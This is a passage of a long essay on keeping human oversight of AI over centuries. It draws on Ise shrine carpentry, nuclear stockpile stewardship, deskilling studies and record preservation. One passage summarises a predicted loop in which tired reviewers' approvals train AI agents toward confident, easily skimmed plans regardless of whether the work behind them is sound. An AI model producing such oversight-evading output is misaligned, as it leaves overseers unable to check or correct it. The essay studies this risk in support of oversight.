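Institutions can preserve a rarely used skill by creating a regular need for it. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the two main buildings of a Shinto shrine complex every twenty years. The first rebuilding was in 690 and the sixty-second in 2013. A carpenter can take part as an apprentice in his twenties, lead the work in his forties and advise in his sixties, so apprentices at each rebuilding work with people who have done it before.

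The carpenters do much more than practice in a single burst every twenty years. Preparations take about eight years, the complex has more than a hundred smaller shrines that also need repair and rebuilding, and carpenters elsewhere in Japan use many of the same techniques. If they practiced only in that burst, they would lose almost all their skill before the next one at Benkard's rate. The ordinary work is probably more important to their skill than the famous event.

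The 2013 rebuilding cost about 55 billion yen, then more than $500 million, which the shrine paid from its own funds and donations. It used more than 10,000 cypress logs, and craftspeople also remade some 1,600 treasures and garments. A skill like this depends on materials as well as people. Ise had used up the large trees in its own forest centuries ago, and in the 1920s its foresters began a two-hundred-year plan to grow replacements.

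Civil war and poverty interrupted the tradition, stopping the full rebuilding of the Outer Shrine between 1434 and 1563 and of the Inner Shrine between 1462 and 1585. In the meantime, the shrines had only repairs and temporary buildings. When the work resumed, nobody alive had taken part in a full rebuilding, so the builders had to rely on records and general carpentry. Historians think the builders of 1585 moved the Inner Shrine's treasure houses from behind the main hall to either side of it, and the houses did not return to their old position until 1889.

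The rebuilding of the Ise shrine shows that people can recover a craft after a gap of more than a century, at least if they keep practising related crafts in the meantime. But the rebuilt shrine may differ from the original, because each team compares its work with the previous building and can copy its mistakes. Since the aim is to build the same thing each time, the carpenters also get little practice with unfamiliar problems, which are mostly what an overseer of self-improving AI would face.

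### Looking after bombs without exploding them

American nuclear weapons designers had to keep their skills after they could no longer practise them in nuclear tests. The United States ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests, and stopped developing weapons with new, untested designs. Congress then required a programme of *stockpile stewardship* to maintain the existing weapons without nuclear explosions.

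Under this programme, staff take some warheads apart each year to check for ageing, and replace parts that are wearing out. They study how materials behave using lasers, X-rays and experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. They feed the results into computer simulations, which they check against data from the old tests. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether they see a need to resume testing.

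Maintaining nuclear weapons costs far more than rebuilding a shrine. The National Nuclear Security Administration estimated that it spent $2.1 billion on refurbishing weapons between 2003 and 2008, though the Government Accountability Office found its cost data incomplete. The agency's whole weapons budget, which also covers factories and new production, was about $19 billion in 2024. The United States has kept confidence in its weapons for decades. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that refurbishment could extend the life of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence. But it warned that an unstable programme could drive away the experts the work depended on. In 2015 Congress added a programme to give staff practice in designing weapons as well as maintaining them.

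In 2000, simulations could not show whether a substitute for Fogbank would work, but by 2007 they had improved enough to make developing one worthwhile. Relying on simulations has also caused problems. GAO reports that during the B61 refurbishment, the NNSA assumed that computer modelling would get a component right and that a physical test would confirm it, so its schedule left no time for failures. Some tests failed, and the Air Force and reviewers from another laboratory advised a delay, but the NNSA went ahead with production to meet its deadlines.

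Stewardship cannot preserve the experience of being proved wrong by a nuclear test. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that computer programs did not replace human judgement, and they and their colleagues had learned from test explosions whose judgement was good. A designer who was thirty at the last test in 1992 turned sixty-four in 2026. Younger designers can learn from the old data and from the people who collected it, but few have predicted how a full nuclear explosion would go and then found that they were wrong.

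The grid office would have one advantage, because it could test its engineers with planted faults as often as it liked. It would still need people who could run the grid by hand. It might test them by blacking out a small town, with plenty of warning, but no government would let it black out the whole country for a test.

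## Whether using AI weakens the people who must oversee it

The grid office's engineers could take part in exercises every year and still lose skill if they let AI do the everyday tasks that once trained them. *Deskilling* happens when a person or group loses an ability because a machine now does the task. Psychologists have studied it in pilots and plant operators for decades, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in doctors, students and programmers who work with AI.

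### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation in factories and cockpits leaves human operators less prepared to take over when it fails. Engineers automate a process because operators make mistakes, but they still rely on operators to handle failures. Watching a machine gives operators little practice, and machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than the routine work did.

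Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little human direction. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they describe a loop that could make each version of a system harder to oversee than the last:

1. People hand work to an agent, so they get less practice at finding evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something looks wrong.
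2. With less practice, and more output than anyone could read, they turn to shortcuts. Programmers take an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. Because the agent is usually right, learned carelessness sets in, and people approve its work without much thought.
4. The developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next version on it. Training then rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, whether or not the work behind them is sound.
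5. People find the new version even easier to approve, and they practise still less.

Some evidence supports the first three steps, but the last two are a prediction, and nobody has yet observed the whole cycle. Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. This would reduce the effect of tired reviewers on the next version, but it would also give alert reviewers less chance to correct that version. If the loop exists, it would have plenty of time to take effect over the grid system's forty-eight replacements.

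People have worried about earlier tools for similar reasons, often wrongly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. But many of those pupils were also learning arithmetic by hand. A calculator also leaves its user to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI agent can make the plan, carry it out and write the report. The paper leaves open whether this difference matters.

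### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the procedures that doctors did without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Nineteen doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, performed these 1,443 procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

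The patients had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many diagnostic procedures in the second period. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other known differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences probably remained. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.

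Another of the study's figures fits this criticism. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below their own rate before the AI was introduced. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later figures would be low. But the second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so at least one known difference should have raised the rate.

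In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their effort elsewhere, for example to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team described its study as a way of generating hypotheses.

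A longer study in Japan found no such decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms, comparing 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, and weaker doctors stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the results but noted that the team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners.

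In the Japanese data, doctors also found invasive cancer more than twice as often in patients they examined without AI as in those they examined with it, according to a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The letter suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would make doctors' work worse while they use the AI, even if their unaided skill never declined.

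The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
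| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but it did not measurably help or harm their later work. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, and people who get little from a tool may never depend on it. Three of the less experienced doctors each did at most 25 procedures in the last period, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

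Together, these studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely, at least over a few years. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish result as a signal from a single study.

Some skills may also fade faster than others. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study of airline pilots, which found that their ability to handle the controls held up fairly well after years of automation, but their ability to keep track of the flight, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next declined more. An overseer depends mainly on these latter skills. If the grid office's exercises covered only which switches to throw, they would preserve the skills least at risk.

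### Experiments with learners

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients. Most of them have tested people who were still learning, over much shorter periods.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Fan (2026) summarises the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better at practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A third group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better at practice than students without AI, and the two groups' exam results were not detectably different.

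In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, mostly junior, learning an unfamiliar software library. Half of them had an AI assistant. A few minutes after finishing two tasks, they all took a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the rest, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial. The AI users had not worked significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails, which is close to what an overseer does. The research came from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no obvious reason to want this result.

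AI may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on twelve fraction problems, and some of the participants used a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

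The experiment's design caused part of that gap. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed many weak solvers from the group without AI but hardly any from the other group, because the chatbot had answered for them. In a second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, so people may have cared less about continuing than an engineer would in a blackout.

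People who had asked the chatbot for answers did worst in the second experiment:

| How people used the chatbot | Share of AI group | Solved afterwards, unaided | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| *No chatbot available* | – | 77% | 7% |

All the groups had scored about equally well on the test beforehand. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked only for hints may have been more motivated from the start.

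Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate how often people use AI from how much they think for themselves. They gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. In the middle of the session, some people could give up a few points to learn one object's correct position. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake.

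Almost everyone improved between the first and last parts of the session, when nobody had help, but people who had cheap help in between improved less. They gained 1.32 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.95 for people who never had access to help. This difference is weak evidence because it would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. People who spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help learned more, although here too the more motivated people may have chosen to work longer alone. The number of times people asked for help did not predict how much they learned.

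AI has also improved people's unaided skill. Fan describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which those who had an AI assistant did better on a later test without it, and kept most of the gain a week later. The people who gained most had asked it to explain concepts. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and advised them, and they improved a great deal. These results are evidence that using AI doesn't always weaken people.

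### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas decades before they saw an AI system. If they did lose some skill, they could probably recover it, and they could have noticed their results getting worse. The junior programmers had no such skill to lose, and most of them had no way to know what they would have learned without AI help.

Fan argues that this difference explains much of the disagreement about AI and skills. Records of how people use AI at work mostly show skilled people applying what they already know, and their output often improves. Experiments on students and beginners test whether people are gaining new skills. A company could see excellent results for years while its experts used AI well and its recruits learned little.

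In 1983, Bainbridge similarly wrote that the first people to watch over automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

Over centuries, failing to learn skills is a greater danger than losing them after training, because each generation passes its shortfall on to the next. Suppose every engineer loses a fifth of their unaided skill by working with AI, but each recruit first trains to the full standard. The office then stays at 80 per cent of the founders' skill in every generation. If each generation instead learns only 80 per cent of what its teachers could do, the office will have 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, of the original skill after eight handovers. Some trainees would surpass their teachers, as in Henrich's model, but usually through long independent practice, which easy access to AI may reduce.

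Recruits may also have fewer jobs to learn in. Fan cites early studies in which companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. Companies save money by giving routine work to machines instead of beginners, but beginners often become experts by doing that work. A company can hire experts from elsewhere for a while, but an overseer that needs rare specialists might find that nobody else has trained any.

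Some people use AI to learn things they would otherwise never have attempted. In a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 37 per cent described doing work that had been beyond their reach. These are the developers' own accounts, though, and someone who can produce something with AI may not be able to judge it. Choudhuri also warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably check its own work.

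### Which remedies have been tested

The experiments mostly support leaving the mental work to the person. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who used AI to ask about concepts scored 65 per cent or more on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). The programmers chose their own approach, so asking about concepts may not explain the higher scores. Bastani and colleagues' trial of a hint-giving tutor provides better evidence because the researchers assigned students to the tutor at random. The tutor seems to have prevented most of the harm caused by the ordinary chatbot, but it did not detectably improve exam results.

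Making people work harder does not always help. In a trial that Fan describes, students given only questions to reflect on often did nothing with them, while those also given direct advice revised their work more. A recruit at the grid office would probably need some answers before good questions would help.

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies for professional overseers, and the evidence for them is thinner:

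- *An independent first judgment.* Reviewers record their own view before they see what the AI recommends. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar devices in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), and found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also liked these versions less. The experiment measured decisions made on the spot, and did not test whether people kept their skills for longer.
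- *Regular practice without AI.* Doctors and hospitals could schedule days with the system off. The Polish and Japanese doctors in effect did this already, since both groups worked without AI about half the time. Detection fell in Poland and held up in Japan, so the two studies give no clear answer.
- *Rotation.* Staff move between tasks, or between aided and unaided versions of the same task. Nobody seems to have compared different schedules in a trial, so an overseer would have to guess how much unaided work is enough.
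- *Planted errors.* Like planted faults in a copy of the grid system, known mistakes in an AI system's output can reveal a decline but cannot reverse it, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest sending reviewers who miss the errors for a break or retraining. They also warn that managers could misuse such monitoring to rate employees.

An overseer would have to test its staff without AI to know whether any remedy worked. In the puzzle experiment, people did worse alone than one would have predicted from their results with help. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. The grid office could do the same for its engineers and publish both figures, so that the legislature could see if the gap between them grew.

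### From minutes to centuries

The technology is too new for any study to have followed people who learned their profession with AI through a whole career. Liu and colleagues measured the effects of ten to fifteen minutes with a chatbot. The programmers took their quiz within minutes of finishing, and the puzzle experiment lasted about an hour. In a longer test that Fan describes, 120 undergraduates took a surprise exam after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower. The colonoscopy studies cover between six months and a few years.

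These results do not provide a yearly rate of decline that can be projected forward. If the fall in the Polish clinics had continued at the same pace, for example, the doctors would have stopped finding adenomas altogether within fifteen months. In practice, skills settle at new levels, people adapt, and employers change their training when something goes wrong. The AI systems in these studies will also look primitive by 2267, and perhaps by 2030.

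The mechanism may hold for longer than the measured effects. Difficult skills will probably still take practice, so an office that lets AI do all the difficult work should expect its recruits to learn less. How much less depends on choices that the office and its funders would make repeatedly. In every budget, they would have a reason to cut unaided practice, because it is slower than using AI and usually produces worse work at the time.

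The decline might not show in official results either. Fan reports a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform after the release of ChatGPT. Students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were improving.

Overseers could do without some lost skills. If doctors forgot how to find adenomas unaided, hospitals could still check an AI system by counting how many of its patients later developed bowel cancer, though this would take good records and several years. The grid office could count blackouts in the same way, but it would need engineers who could judge the system's plans for themselves when the harm was rare, slow to appear or too serious to wait for.

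Fan proposes that, with people's consent, records of their AI use be linked to their results on later tests taken without AI. A long-lived overseer would suit such a study. The grid office could randomly vary how much AI its recruits use in training, test them unaided every year, and continue for decades. But by the time the results covered a full career, the last engineers who had learned without AI would be retiring, so the office would have to act on the early findings while those engineers could still teach.

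## How records survive and stay readable

Once everyone who worked with an early version of the grid system has died, the office can learn about that version only from records. In August 2267 its staff might want to know whether any earlier version cut the rural district's power at night, and who allowed it. The old logs may have been destroyed, or the staff may be unable to find, read or trust them.

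### Four ways to lose a record

Fire can destroy digital records as well as paper ones. In 1922, during the Irish Civil War, an explosion and fire wrecked the Public Record Office in Dublin, which held documents going back to the thirteenth century. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files, which had no external backup.

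Sometimes a record still exists but people cannot find it. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a case about a police car chase, the majority of the US Supreme Court relied on a video and was "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself", according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The opinion gave a web link to the video, but FindLaw, a legal news site, later reported that the link no longer led there. The court often moves files on its website without correcting the old links.

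People may also find a record and be unable to read it. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by collecting a new survey from about a million people. It published the results on laser discs that needed a special player. Within about fifteen years few players still worked, though anyone who knew Latin could still read the parchment original. Researchers had to write an emulator, a program that imitates an obsolete machine, to make the new survey readable again.

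Finally, people may be able to read a record but have no reason to trust it. For centuries popes cited a document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave them power over the western Roman Empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that its Latin came from long after Constantine's time. Honest records can also become untrustworthy. When engineers in Hungary reassessed a radioactive waste facility, they found old measurements but could not tell how their predecessors had processed them, so they had to repeat some of the work. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that helps countries manage nuclear waste, describes this case in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019).

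Extra copies protect a record against fire, but they don't help anyone to interpret or check it.

### Medieval books and dead links

Historians can count the medieval books that survive, but estimating how many disappeared is harder. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, borrowed a method from ecology. Ecologists who survey a forest never see every species, so they estimate how many they missed from the number they saw only once or twice. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many more that nobody saw.

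The researchers treated each medieval tale of heroes or knights as a species, and each surviving manuscript or fragment as a sighting. They found 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these works, 326 survive in a single manuscript (f₁) and 143 in two (f₂). The ecologists' formula then gives a minimum for the number of lost works:

f₁² / (2f₂) = 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372.

About 1,170 works therefore once existed, of which 68 per cent survive. An extension of the method suggests that there were once about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 9 per cent survive. Earlier estimates from medieval library catalogues came to about 7 per cent, so two different methods roughly agree. The formula gives a minimum, so the true losses may be greater, but some "lost" works may be in libraries that have not catalogued them. *Forgotten Books* covers only fiction, but *Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies the same method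 to Gregorian chant.

| Language | Works that survive | Manuscripts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 38.6% | 4.9% |

Five times as many French manuscripts survive as Icelandic ones, yet a much larger share of French works has disappeared. One reason is that a smaller share of the French manuscripts survived. Another, according to Kestemont and colleagues, is that scribes copied some French works very often and many others hardly at all, while Icelandic scribes spread their copies more evenly. An archive could lose an overseer's test results in the same way if it keeps only one copy of them but hundreds of copies of the annual report.

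Many of the lost books were reused for their tough parchment rather than destroyed by fire or rot. Bookbinders cut it into strips to strengthen spines, tailors made measures from it, and someone used one Norse manuscript to stiffen a bishop's mitre. These people probably saw no value in the text, and an office might delete its old logs for the same reason.

Web pages disappear much faster. *Perma* (2014), a study by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues, distinguishes *link rot*, where a link opens nothing, from *reference rot*, where it opens a page that no longer contains what the author cited. The US Supreme Court had cited internet material 555 times since 1996, and half the links no longer led to the original information (ABA Journal, *Link rot in SCOTUS decisions documented; half don't go to original material*). For the *Harvard Law Review* between 1999 and 2012,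 the figure was 70 per cent (ABA Journal, *'Link rot' is degrading legal research and case cites*). An earlier study had found that almost a third of the websites cited in Supreme Court opinions no longer worked. Pages that still open but have changed probably explain most of the gap between a third and a half.

A changed page can be worse than a missing one, because readers may not notice the change. Justice Samuel Alito cited a website in a 2011 opinion, and someone later replaced its content with a comment on how fleeting online information is (Perma.cc, 2015). That change was easy to notice. Perma.cc, a library-run service, lets authors save a copy of a page when they cite it. The Supreme Court has also begun to post copies of the web pages it cites.

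### Copying against storing

Suppose an archive has five copies of a document, and each copy has a 50 per cent chance of being lost in any century. If nobody replaces lost copies, each has a one-in-eight chance of lasting three centuries, and the chance that all five disappear is (7/8)⁵, or about 51 per cent. If an archivist checks the copies at the end of every century and replaces the missing ones, the document disappears only if all five are lost in the same century. The chance of that is 1/32 in any one century, and 1 − (31/32)³, or about 9 per cent, over three. Without an archivist, the archive would need eighteen copies to do as well.

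This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but they often don't. In a *common-cause failure*, a single fault defeats several safeguards that were meant to be independent. Five copies in one building can burn together. Five in different cities can all become unreadable if they use the same file format, or disappear if one agency pays for them all and loses its budget. The last column of the table adds a 5 per cent chance per century of a disaster that destroys every copy.

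| Copies | Total loss in 300 years, independent failures only | With a shared disaster as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five, left alone | 51% | 58% |
| Ten, left alone | 26% | 37% |
| Five, restored each century | 9% | 22% |
| Ten, restored each century | 0.3% | 14.5% |

Doubling the restored copies from five to ten almost eliminates the risk from independent failures, but the shared disaster keeps the overall risk at 14 per cent or more, however many copies there are. Once more copies barely reduce the risk, the archive should stop adding similar ones and make them differ in location, format, owner and funding. Irish historians have reconstructed part of what burned in 1922 because other archives, some abroad, had transcripts and duplicates.

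Restoration has its own risks, since each new copy can introduce a mistake or a deliberate change. In 1970, a time capsule project buried two identical capsules at Osaka Castle in Japan. The organizers planned to have one opened in 2000 and every hundred years afterwards to check and preserve its contents, and to keep the other sealed for up to 5,000 years. An archive could similarly refresh its working copies and leave one set untouched for comparison.

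### Warning people about nuclear waste

The most thorough planning for long-lived records concerns nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Early planners mostly wanted to frighten people away. In 1981 the US Department of Energy convened a panel on how to keep people from digging into buried waste by accident. One of its consultants, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, proposed an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, anthropologists, linguists and other experts who would choose their own successors. They would know the truth about the site, while legends and rituals would keep everyone else away. Two philosophers, Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri, suggested breeding cats that changed colour near radiation, and spreading songs and stories that told people to leave if their cat changed colour. In 1993 another panel considered covering a site in New Mexico with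 giant spikes, a "Landscape of Thorns", and including the message "This place is not a place of honor".

Sebeok's priesthood would make a poor overseer. If its members forgot something or began to abuse their position, nobody outside would know enough to correct them. But Sebeok also proposed, more practically, planning no more than three generations ahead and asking each period to update the message for the next.

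From 2011 to 2018 the Nuclear Energy Agency ran a programme on records, knowledge and memory, with 21 organisations from 14 countries. It moved away from scaring people and towards helping them make informed decisions, for several reasons:

- Nobody can make people forget a place safely. At Hanford in Washington state, where the United States made plutonium, workers buried waste between 1945 and 1975 at a spot they considered remote. They left it unmarked to avoid attention, and people later came across it while digging for something else.
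- Threats lose their force. Warnings did not keep robbers out of the pyramids, and later generations may think of radiation as an old superstition.
- Future people may have good reasons to open a site, such as repairing it or recovering its copper. The agency thought that they should be able to decide for themselves.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) defends keeping records against some people in the industry who still object that forgetting a site would make it safer, or that endless remembering would burden future generations. It argues that those generations will live with the waste anyway, and that records help them to do so. This argument is more convincing for nuclear waste than it would be for AI. Regulators require a repository to stay safe even if every record disappears, so records there are an extra protection, whereas the grid office could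 not do its job without them.

Japan's tsunami stones have had mixed success as warnings to later generations. A tsunami destroyed the village of Aneyoshi in 1896, and the survivors rebuilt it in the same place. After another tsunami in 1933, they moved uphill and put up a stone warning people not to build below it. People credit the stone with saving the village in 1960 and again in 2011. In many other places, people ignored similar stones or did not know about them. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that the stones worked where schools taught about them and communities held commemorations.

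### Thirty-five ways to remember

The programme mainly produced a list of 35 mechanisms in nine groups. None is likely to work alone for centuries, so the agency recommends combining several that refer to one another. Most of the 35 have a plausible equivalent for people overseeing AI.

| Group | Examples for nuclear waste | Possible version for the grid office |
|---|---|---|
| Record sets and summaries | Key information file | Short public guide to each AI system |
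| Memory institutions | Archives, libraries, museums | Deposits in the national archive |
| Markers | Stones, buried objects | Notices in control rooms saying where the records are |
| Time capsules | Sealed boxes at the site | Offline copies with a set opening date |
| Culture, education and art | Local history, school lessons | Lessons on why the office exists |
| Knowledge management | Tools for retaining staff knowledge | Recorded interviews with retiring engineers |
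| Oversight provisions | Monitoring, planned responsibilities | A named successor for every archive |
| International mechanisms | Treaties, shared inventories | Copies with similar offices abroad |
| Regulatory framework | National rules, safeguards | A legal duty to deposit records |

The agency itself developed the two mechanisms in the first group. A *key information file* is a document of about 40 pages that tells non-specialists where a site is, what it contains and why it exists. Schools, libraries and town halls would all have copies. A *set of essential records* would be a small fraction of the many thousands of records a site produces, containing the details specialists would need. There would be at least two copies, one at the site and one in the national archive. Keeping fewer records makes it easier to copy them, use durable materials and avoid what the agency calls "keep everything,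 find nothing".

Someone then has to choose what to keep. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Compiling a Set of Essential Records for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) starts from three things future people might want to do: assess the site's safety for themselves, trace why their predecessors made certain decisions, or retrieve material. It says nobody can predict what they will need, so it bases the choice on what specialists need today. This approach is sensible, but it would not have preserved the recipe for Fogbank, the American warhead material, because the people who made it didn't know which impurity mattered.

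The programme also studied 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States where people had lost track of waste. Information often disappeared within decades. The usual causes were weak rules, lack of money, staff turnover and carelessness, and physical decay of the records mattered least. Some people had destroyed records to avoid prosecution or embarrassment. The researchers chose these sites because information had been lost, so the study can't show how often such losses happen. It suggests that an overseer should worry less about how durable the discs are than about who looks after them.

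The agency continued this work in 2025 with *Remembering the Past in the Future*, the proceedings of a 2022 workshop in Belgium. The proceedings note that most earlier studies dealt with either the next few decades or the very distant future. Few considered the centuries in between, when institutions might still be monitoring a site. That period matters most for human institutions overseeing AI across centuries.

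The workshop took place in Dessel, a town that agreed to host the less dangerous kind of nuclear waste, which stays radioactive for about 300 years. In return, residents asked for a fund for local projects and a building, Tabloo, that serves as a visitor and community centre. People who use the building for other reasons will keep coming across the story of the waste.

At the Nuclear Energy Agency's October 2025 symposium in Yokohama, its director-general, William Magwood, said that even the most advanced systems can fail without good knowledge management (*Building holistic information, data and knowledge management for radioactive waste*). Magwood has also cited Maxey Flats, an American waste site where poor records led to enormous clean-up costs, according to the Japanese industry association JAIF. The agency's *Symposium on Information, Data and Knowledge Management for Radioactive Waste*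 warns that digital tools have made large amounts of data easier to search but also liable to become obsolete. The agency's expert group is still working on the key information file, and about twenty members used it as their example at a workshop described in Holtorf's *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste* (2026).

Nobody knows yet whether any of this will work. The agency thinks the only fair test is whether each generation accepts the responsibility and passes it on, which would take centuries. It reviewed the rules in twelve countries and found that all of them required operators to keep some records, mostly for licensing, but none required anyone to maintain the ability to understand the records.

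### What an AI overseer would need

The agency's three examples apply fairly well to AI. The staff of 2267 might want to test an old version of the grid system for themselves, find out why someone approved it, or bring it back if the current version fails. For this they would need several kinds of record:

- *Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. Storing forty-eight versions of that size would cost a grid company very little.
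- *Training data* could help to explain a model's habits, for example whether old demand figures had taught it to treat rural customers as the easiest to cut off. These files can be far larger than the weights, and they may contain personal or copyrighted material.
- *Evaluation logs* should record the exact tests, the model's answers, the scoring method and the version tested. Without the scoring method, the results would be as hard to use as the Hungarian measurements.
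- *Reasons for decisions* include who approved a version, what they rejected and who objected. A final report often leaves out the objections.
- *Working hardware and software* are necessary to run the weights. An emulator could replace the original chips, but different chips round numbers differently, so the old model might not give exactly the same answers.

Current law requires developers to keep only some of this, and not for long. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as safety components in electricity supply, must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market or into use. Providers and users must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties do not apply yet because legislators postponed them. Developers of general-purpose models must already keep their technical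 documentation up to date, and a developer based outside the EU needs a representative there who keeps a copy for ten years. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety documents and to keep anything they redact for five years.

If the grid company followed only the European rules, it could delete its 2027 logs in 2028 and the first version's documentation in 2037. None of these laws requires anyone to preserve the weights, the full training data or a machine that could run the model. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to help current regulators investigate current products, and ten years may be enough for that. European data protection law even requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, with an exception for archives in the public interest.

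Some companies go further voluntarily. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. But many companies disappear within a decade, often through mergers. A buyer might keep the old weights, but it would not have made the promise.

A legislature could instead require the grid company to deposit its records with an independent archive before each new version of the system goes into use. A company has the strongest reason to get rid of its logs after something has gone wrong, so the archive should already have them by then. Copying the weights widely would be dangerous, since a thief could study them to find the system's weaknesses. Keeping them at a few guarded, offline sites in different places would be safer. Libraries and offices abroad could hold the public summaries.

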